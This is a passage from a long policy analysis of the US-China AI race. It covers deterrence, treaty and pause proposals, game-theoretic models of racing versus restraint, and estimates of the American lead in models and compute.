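Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the lower rungs of the ladder would usually be enough, and that attacking is much easier than defending. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees. They believe the standoff already exists by default, but want states to make it safer by spelling out the ladder in advance, placing data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections so that nobody bombs a data centre that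 only runs a chatbot. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. So their alternative to treaties would also end up needing some kind of agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see an advantage in this kind of deterrence, because mutual sabotage would slow both sides down. But they worry that AI could make data centres very hard to spy on or hack. That would leave a missile strike as the only threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable.

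Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat is believable. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again to prevent a decisive Chinese advantage. The greatest danger is probably that one government will disbelieve a threat the other intends to carry out.

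Deterrence by sabotage would do little to protect a state's citizens from their own government. A president who used AI to take control at home, without developing anything close to superintelligence, might give China no reason to interfere.

### What a race would risk

How much a state should give up for any of these arrangements depends on how bad the race would be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a race would be very bad for both sides, because each would risk being overtaken, going to war and losing control of AI.

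At most one side can win a race, so a government that starts one may lose it. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win and then set the world's safety rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on the United States reaching superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either intimidating China into accepting its rules or overthrowing the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. The plan also depends on Washington using its lead to work on safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so.

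A race would raise the risk of war partly by pushing armies to automate, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its forces. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already the most likely place for the two powers to fight.

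An AI race could end in loss of control, a danger that earlier arms races lacked. Building powerful AI is faster without care, so a race rewards carelessness, and the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who consider defeat intolerable would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

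This shared danger gives both governments a selfish reason to hold back, if they believe in it. Rendall and colleagues make a much stronger case against racing than for any particular treaty. They are unsure whether states would accept enough monitoring for a moratorium, and they expect that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### Whether restraint would concentrate power too

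An authority strong enough to stop superintelligence everywhere might itself be dangerous. MIRI's draft agreement would gather AI chips in monitored facilities and track researchers, including their employment. Each country would have an agency to punish forbidden research. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse these powers, but they argue that without an agreement a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people will control it. They think inspectors and chip registers are a small danger by comparison, and that a narrow mandate and transparency would reduce it further.

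The reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever built it, because nobody can seize a system that doesn't exist. But it rests on comparing the treaty only with an unrestrained race. For anyone who expects AI to stay widely available or to improve more slowly, the treaty would mean accepting new police powers to prevent something that might not happen.

The mutual veto protects the United States and China from each other, but it doesn't protect other countries from the two of them acting together, or Chinese citizens from their own government. China already watches its researchers closely, and an agreement would oblige it to watch them more closely. In the United States, the new powers would probably go to the executive, which used export law in June 2026 to take two models off the market.

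Pacing raises a milder version of the problem, because it might preserve the current order of companies. Karpf points out that Amodei is asking for a slowdown while his company is winning and preparing to go public. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Altman has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of AI's two major risks, but he too runs one of the leading companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would test any new rule by whether it creates machinery that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. They would set a danger threshold for automated AI research in advance. If a company crossed it, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to spreading existing AI. This would give officials fewer powers than a licensing system, although they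 would still have to decide where the threshold lies.

### Hostile language about China

Amodei wants China to agree to limits eventually, but he told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses him of agitating for the AI cold war he says he doesn't want. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese response was that the September essay came from a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

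Amodei's defence is that the lead would make an agreement possible. He wants to widen it over the next three to five years by restricting chips and preventing the theft of models, which he thinks would give both sides more room to negotiate. He also has to persuade Americans who regard any slowdown as surrender, and he might lose their support if he took a friendlier tone. Enemies can still reach agreements, as when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union without hiding its hostility.

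The terms of the offer seem a bigger problem than the tone. China would have to put up with years of tighter controls and then negotiate from a weaker position. Bauschard asks how Beijing would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It might bargain, but it might also make catching up its overriding priority. Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race could push China into one even if it isn't racing now. MIRI's draft avoids this difficulty because the United States would give up its lead in exchange for the treaty, but that makes Washington much harder to persuade.

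Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether coordination is as hard as people assume. She notes that four of the people apparently swept along by the race are warning that AI is a huge and imminent danger. If a few people could stop, the "forces" behind the race may be weaker than they look. This is a fair challenge to the heads of American companies, several of whom backed Amodei's plan, but it is less helpful with governments, since President Trump rejected a slowdown and Beijing was suspicious of one.

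### Whether slowing down is enough

Supporters of a ban think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Representative Greg Casar wrote on the night the second essay appeared that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where slowing down isn't enough.

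Some safety researchers agree that the plan has gaps. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators can't approve models one at a time, because nobody can reliably predict what a model might do. Official approval could then make dangerous work look safe. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint about the July statement, writing that if experts disagreed over a bridge the way they disagree over AI, the authorities would close it immediately.

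Amodei answers that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of these reasons is about rivalry. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, China is not his main reason for opposing a ban, and a treaty wouldn't change his mind.

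The critics are right that a wait of two or three months wouldn't prevent superintelligence. But Casar's bill, like any American law, has limited reach. If MIRI's estimate of six months was roughly right, an American ban would delay superintelligence only briefly unless other countries joined, and would leave others to decide how to build it. A ban needs China's agreement much more than pacing does, because a country can stay ahead if it slows down by less than its lead, but not if it stops for good.

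## Whether racing is rational: the payoffs worked through

An agreement to hold back will last only if each side would rather keep it than cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that both sides would rather cheat, because "breakout" was too easy. With superintelligence close, each government would be tempted to race for it and would fear that the other was about to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage. Whether he was right depends on how a government values a few possible outcomes.

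### An invented example

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers here are made up to show how the reasoning works, and don't come from any published estimate. Mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and disaster is worth −20. If anyone races, there is a chance p of a disaster that hits both sides. If both race and avoid disaster, each wins half the time. So a government can expect:

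- 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, if it races alone;
- −20p if both race, because the wins and losses cancel out;
- −10(1 − p) − 20p, or −10 − 10p, if it holds back while the other races.

With a 10% chance of disaster, the payoffs look like this, with the American one first in each cell:

| p = 0.1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | −11, 7 |
| **United States races** | 7, −11 | −2, −2 |

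The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 7 instead of 4 if China holds back, and −2 instead of −11 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get −2, although both would get 4 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does little to prevent it because each side gains by breaking the promise even if it fully trusts the other.

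Now raise the chance of disaster to 30%:

| p = 0.3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | −13, 1 |
| **United States races** | 1, −13 | −6, −6 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, but it is now the worse reply to one that holds back. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, since a government that cheats gets a payoff of 1 instead of 4. Unfortunately, mutual racing is stable too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

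The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma as p rises above 0.2, the point where racing alone is worth 4.

A government in a trust dilemma should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. At p = 0.3, it gains 3 from restraint if the rival also holds back and loses 7 if the rival races, so the rival must be at least 70% likely to hold back. At p = 0.4, the gain and the loss are both 6, so the threshold falls to 50%. A government that puts the odds at even because it has no idea what its rival will do should therefore still race at p = 0.3.

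*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same set-up, except that mutual restraint has a payoff of zero for both sides. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10% chance of disaster, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the post's model, the switch comes at 50% only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good, which seems implausible when the disaster is human extinction.

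Ash has a better point about retaliation. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but on the view Ash is attacking, building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. In the invented example, this makes losing worse. If losing is as bad as disaster, at −20, the switch stays at p = 0.2, because a government choosing between racing alone and mutual restraint doesn't lose the race either way. Fear of losing therefore doesn't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust a government needs, from 70% to about 78% at p = 0.3.

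### Why the case for racing may undermine itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. A system powerful enough to justify a race would also endanger the country that won, and the loss of its democracy is only one of the risks.

The race could also start a war, because a government that expected to lose would have good reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid this. China might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, which its size makes unlikely. Or China might believe that it could win, which would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security would keep Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead,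 but it would also give China more reason to attack.

The third danger is loss of control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system could beat every other advanced AI, existing armies, and any alliance of them. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to keep up or interfere, so the improvement would have to be extremely fast. Methods of control that worked on one generation might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

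Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with a table in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why they think verification could create enough trust even if it is far from perfect.

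In another, less comforting example of theirs, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. So it builds, although it would rather nobody did. It would hold back if it could lower its estimate of the chance that China will build one to below 10%.

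The argument depends on how much a state values winning as well as on the size of the danger. Katzke and Futerman assume, with Kenneth Waltz, that states want security rather than supremacy. Such a state gains little more from winning than from mutual restraint. If winning is worth only 4 in the invented example, the same as mutual restraint, then any chance of disaster makes the game a trust dilemma. If a government prizes supremacy and values winning at 25, the game doesn't become a trust dilemma until p is about 0.47. The assumption is fair to use against Aschenbrenner, who presents the race mainly as self-defence, but less fair against a president who wants to dominate the technology for its own sake.

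*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, by assuming that a government cares about its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A government that pauses alone then loses by definition, and both sides cut work on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) to the minimum. But the formula leaves out disaster. The paper's justification is that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a future one. That may well describe how governments behave, but it doesn't show that they would be right to behave that way.

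Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two governments which recognised each other as rational would have little reason to cheat. This seems too optimistic, because mutual racing is also stable in a trust dilemma. Two rational governments can end up racing if each suspects that the other is about to race.

### When leaders and citizens want different things

So far "the United States" has been one player with one set of preferences. But if concentrated power is among the dangers, the person deciding whether to race may stand to gain from that power.

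Suppose the total chance of disaster in the invented example is 0.4. Of this, 0.15 is the chance of war or loss of control, which is bad for everyone. The other 0.25 is the chance that the country's leader seizes power at home. Citizens value that at −20, like any other disaster, but the leader counts it as winning. Racing alone is then worth 10 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = −2 to citizens, and 10 × 0.85 − 20 × 0.15 = 5.5 to the leader.

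Mutual restraint is worth 4 to both. So citizens are in a trust dilemma and would want to hold back if China did, while their leader would race even if certain that China was holding back. No amount of verification in China would help, because the obstacle to an agreement is in Washington. (The same could be true in Beijing, though a leader who already rules without effective checks has less left to seize.)

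Domestic checks can therefore change the international game in different ways. If the legislature decides whether to race, and votes as citizens would want, the country acts on the citizens' payoff from racing alone, −2, instead of 5.5, and restraint becomes possible. A law that only makes a coup harder could instead put citizens in a prisoner's dilemma with China. If it removed the danger of a seizure completely, and those cases became ordinary victories, the total chance of disaster would fall to 0.15 and racing alone would be worth 5.5 to citizens as well. The dilemma arises as soon as the law gets the chance of a seizure below 0.05.

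Such a law would still be worth having, because it improves the outcome for citizens from −8 to −3 if both countries race. But to help end the race, and not only make winning it safer, domestic law needs rules about who may decide to race as well as rules against coups.

The effect also depends on who might seize power. If it is a company's chief executive, the president loses along with everyone else and has the same reasons as citizens to hold back. Decision-makers can also have private motives unrelated to power. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* commented that, for one ageing decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying. The author doubted that government leaders were taking this into account, but thought the heads of AI companies might be.

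### Racing to the precipice

Governments and companies can also choose how careful to be, which a choice between racing and holding back leaves out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this before there was much of a race to describe. Their assumptions are simple:

- Each of n teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
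- The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first AI.
- The AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that is negative, where n is the number of teams and e is their enmity. Suppose μ = 1, which means that the highest skill adds as much to a team's score as total recklessness does. At full enmity (e = 1), two teams then face a 50% chance of disaster, and five face 80%. If the enmity between two teams is halved, the chance falls to zero. The model is far too simple for these figures to be forecasts, but they show how much the result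 depends on how much the teams mind losing.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter enemies know exactly how skilled both of them are. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety to stay ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams want an agreement.

### Two recent models of states

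*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, models an AI race between two equal countries. Each chooses either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to get artificial general intelligence receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other still has some chance x of finishing first, which is less than half.

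The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of finishing first times the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose first place (A) is worth 10, second place (B) is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 25% chance (x) of beating a reckless one. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × 8 = 2, so mutual caution is stable if the shared cost (c) is above 2. In the RAND paper too, despite its title, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the stakes.

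In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) add the possibility that one side is ahead, which matters for the United States and China. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. In their model, a state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to slower and safer development than to giving up.

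They ask how bad losing control has to be, compared with how good winning is, before a state prefers to pause. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these answers:

| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Trust dilemma |
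| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

The lower threshold falls by roughly half if the loser keeps 30% of the prize, or if technological uncertainty doubles.

In another case, one state would win nine times out of ten if both were equally careful. The leader pauses once losing control is about as bad as winning is good, even if its rival races. The laggard keeps racing until losing control is about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, the leader slows down and the laggard doesn't, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This is a reason to doubt that China would follow an American slowdown out of self-interest, because the state that is behind has more to gain from recklessness.

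They believe governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, and cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. But their model depends on the opinions of the people in charge now. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests that at least one of them hasn't changed his view much.

All of these disasters harm both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) instead analyses a game in which a company that cuts corners endangers only its own winnings. If companies must commit to one policy, only mutual recklessness is stable when the maximum risk is below about 0.515, and only mutual caution is stable above about 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are stable. A large enough private risk makes caution the best choice even against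 a reckless rival, but a shared risk gives less reason for caution because the careful side may still die in the other's accident.

### Many companies, hidden capabilities and repeated play

Two-player games leave out most of the companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct what their companies do, which is hard to reconcile with the American government's conduct in 2026, when it intervened over one model at a time. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could be in both governments' interests and still fail because a company expected to gain from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 model of pre-emption, leaves races among more than two players to later work, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a repeated race to any number of companies.

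*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams usually mean more danger, and suggests encouraging teams to merge. Forethought instead advised against a single national project because it would concentrate power. The paper's model can't settle this disagreement because the only disaster it includes is an AI that goes wrong. A merged project that worked perfectly and put one person in charge of the country would count as a success in the model.

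Most of the simple games also assume that each side knows how strong the other is. In practice, a company may use its best models internally for months before outsiders see them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found in a two-company model that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and have no agreement to keep. When two sides are trying to hold back together, each needs to see whether the other is doing so.

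Finally, governments choose repeatedly, so they can watch each other and punish cheating later, which often makes cooperation easier. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let both countries benefit from ordinary AI in each round until general intelligence arrives and ends the game. Each country threatens to accelerate forever if the other does so once. Cooperation can then survive even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, if the normal pace yields more in the meantime and the final breakthrough is unlikely in any one round. As the breakthrough gets closer, the countries have fewer rounds left to lose, so the threat weakens. By this reasoning, an agreement would be easiest to keep while superintelligence still seemed far off and hardest just before someone could build it.

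Repeated play can also intensify competition. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Adding repeated play, sudden new weapons or the option of striking first makes the competition more intense. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the game includes risks that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

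## How large the American lead is and what regulation would cost of it

How long a country can slow down without falling behind depends on how far ahead it is. The longest-running estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months after the first American model did, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

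### What the measures miss

The size of the American lead in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2026, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download, and most of which are Chinese) have been 8 points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI equates to a four-month lag. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, so the leading models seem to have been improving faster than that recently. When progress speeds up, the same gap in ability amounts to fewer months, even if China isn't catching up in ability.

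The index also dates models by their public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Another problem is that companies train for the tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many labs buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and that scores directly affect the share price of Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM models.

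In April 2026 the American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used its own tests to put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. In July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. But Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for the same Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

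Percentages make the race look much closer. In April, Stanford's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% (Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). Rogelberg (2026) notes that this comparison uses scores from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Many everyday questions are too easy to separate the strongest models. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3% gap on another benchmark, LiveBench, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4 (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Neither percentage shows how long the gap would take to close.

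Rankings can also change quickly. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. In August the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was 3 points behind Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, at 60 to 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, at 47 to 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the wider gap partly to stronger American models and partly to a change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the score.

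The best estimate of the American lead in released models is probably six to eight months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found a similar gap on a narrower measure of hacking ability, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

### A much larger lead in compute

The American lead in compute is far larger than one would expect from a seven-month lead, but its size depends on what is counted. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio of total national compute at about nine to one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares the compute available to the top labs, including what Chinese labs rent abroad, and gets about 16 to one. In chip production the ratio is about 50 to one, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

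Export controls explain much of this. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is projected to supply only 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic and reported by The Decoder.

But Chinese firms still get American chips despite the export controls. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Chinese firms have legally bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits, and Epoch AI found trade patterns consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. The largest channel is renting chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives,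 planning to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and fly home with it.

Enforcement does help. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began requiring export permits. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in autumn 2026, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough chips.

### How copying narrows the gap

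IFP would expect the 16-fold difference in compute to give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the shortfall mostly to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

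80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This follows from IFP's figures if each month of lead corresponds to the same multiple of compute. Halving the lead in months would then reduce a 16-fold compute lead to a fourfold one, because 4 × 4 = 16. The estimate is rough, since it relies on a few published experiments. Distillation also lets a developer use fewer of its own chips, and once one Chinese company has copied a skill, others can copy it from that company, as CNAS (2026) points out.

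Followers also learn by reading papers, hiring people, stealing secrets, or buying last year's training data at a fraction of the price. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release.

American companies have started to hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic reports that these measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The policy researcher Saif Khan estimates that the American lead could almost double if the defences hold. The defences are weakest in programming, because customers have to be able to see the code a model writes. Chinese labs also seem to have copied most in that field.

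So China's AI progress depends partly on America's. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because copying Claude might help ByteDance catch up but would never let it surpass Claude (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). If the United States slowed down, a country trying to overtake it would have fewer new models to copy.

### How large a lead would be enough

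Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, which is why he wants the lead to be as large as possible. His rule makes it seem that choosing a pace is just a matter of subtracting any delay from the lead.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, replied in December 2026 that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that the country needed tighter export controls, so that it would be far enough ahead to feel comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far that was, none of them had a clear answer. If the implicit answer is always "further", the time to slow down never comes. (The present lead falls between the two months that Aschenbrenner thought too little in 2024 and the two years he thought enough for a pause.)

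Qian thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes less from benchmarks than from a fear that China's other supposed advantages, such as talent, electricity and data, will soon start to matter.

On talent, Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. These figures are good evidence against a mass return to China, but they leave out younger people who never went abroad. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share stay there to work.

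China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which Aschenbrenner considered a serious advantage. Qian replies that Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity and that China generates less per person. The per-person comparison seems irrelevant, since a data centre needs spare power near its site. Qian's stronger argument is that electricity can't replace missing chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips, but it would matter much more if China had enough good ones.

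Labs in both countries train mostly on the same Western internet, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese platforms block outside crawlers and rarely share data with each other. This weakens the argument that China has an advantage because a surveillance state can collect more data. Raw text also matters less than it did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that initial training on such text will fall from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while later stages of training, which need specialised data and tasks, will rise from about 5% to 55%. China's industry for producing that kind of data is still young.

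Qian's evidence is persuasive for a slowdown of months, but much less so for an indefinite American pause. Over five or ten years, China might train more researchers, build better chips and finally make use of its electricity.

### What light rules would cost

In 2023, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* argued that the American lead was large enough to allow for guardrails even if they stifled some innovation. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, quantified this argument. It considered rules like those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

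He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he thought a big company might spend $25 million on testing. He thought training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He added another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and technology to track where chips are. That second 1% would presumably cover the audits for hidden loyalties that the law-first programme relies on.

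Suppose the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best. If regulation adds 2% to the cost, the same money will train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best (10 ÷ 1.02). If it adds 1%, the model will be about 9.9 times as large.

It is easier to judge whether 0.2 matters by converting it to days. If the compute used for frontier training grows by a factor of g each year, a rule that raises costs by a fraction c sets a company back by ln(1 + c) ÷ ln g years. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, a 2% rise in costs sets a company back about four and a half days, compared with about five days at fourfold growth and four at sixfold. IFP's scale, on which a 16-fold advantage equals 13 months, gives just under three days. The delay doesn't depend much on the growth rate,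 which matters because Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after about 2027.

David Sacks has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Even on that view, the rules whose effect Alexander estimated would use up about 2% of a seven-month lead.

His 1% is an informed guess, though, and doesn't come from any company's accounts. Companies' spending and losses for other reasons give some sense of scale. Anthropic's defences against distillation may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. Parrack says OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks with little overall loss of speed.

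### What delays would cost

Delays cost far more than paperwork. The same formula, run backwards, shows what rise in training costs would do as much damage as a given delay, at fivefold growth:

| Measure | Time lost | Equivalent rise in training cost | What a tenfold compute advantage is then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules adding 1% | About 2 days | 1% | 9.9 |
| Rules adding 2% | 4 to 5 days | 2% | 9.8 |
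| Six-week delay in training | 42 days | 20% | 8.3 |
| 60-day wait | 60 days | 30% | 7.7 |
| 90-day wait | 90 days | 49% | 6.7 |

A six-week delay like the one Anthropic has accepted for its next model happens once. If the company then continues at its old speed, it stays six weeks behind where it would have been. A 2% cost recurs with every model, but the setback doesn't accumulate, because each model is 2% smaller than it could have been.

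The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei proposes after large jumps in capability would add up. If each wait delayed the next generation of models by its full length and China kept its pace, 60-day waits would use up a seven-month lead in the fourth generation and 90-day waits in the third. At two generations a year, that would take a year and a half to two years.

That is close to the worst case, because during the wait a company could still do research with its older models, and its data centres would keep growing, so the next training run could be larger. China might also slow down for lack of models to copy, but probably not by much, since Amodei's rule would let the company sell its new model in the meantime.

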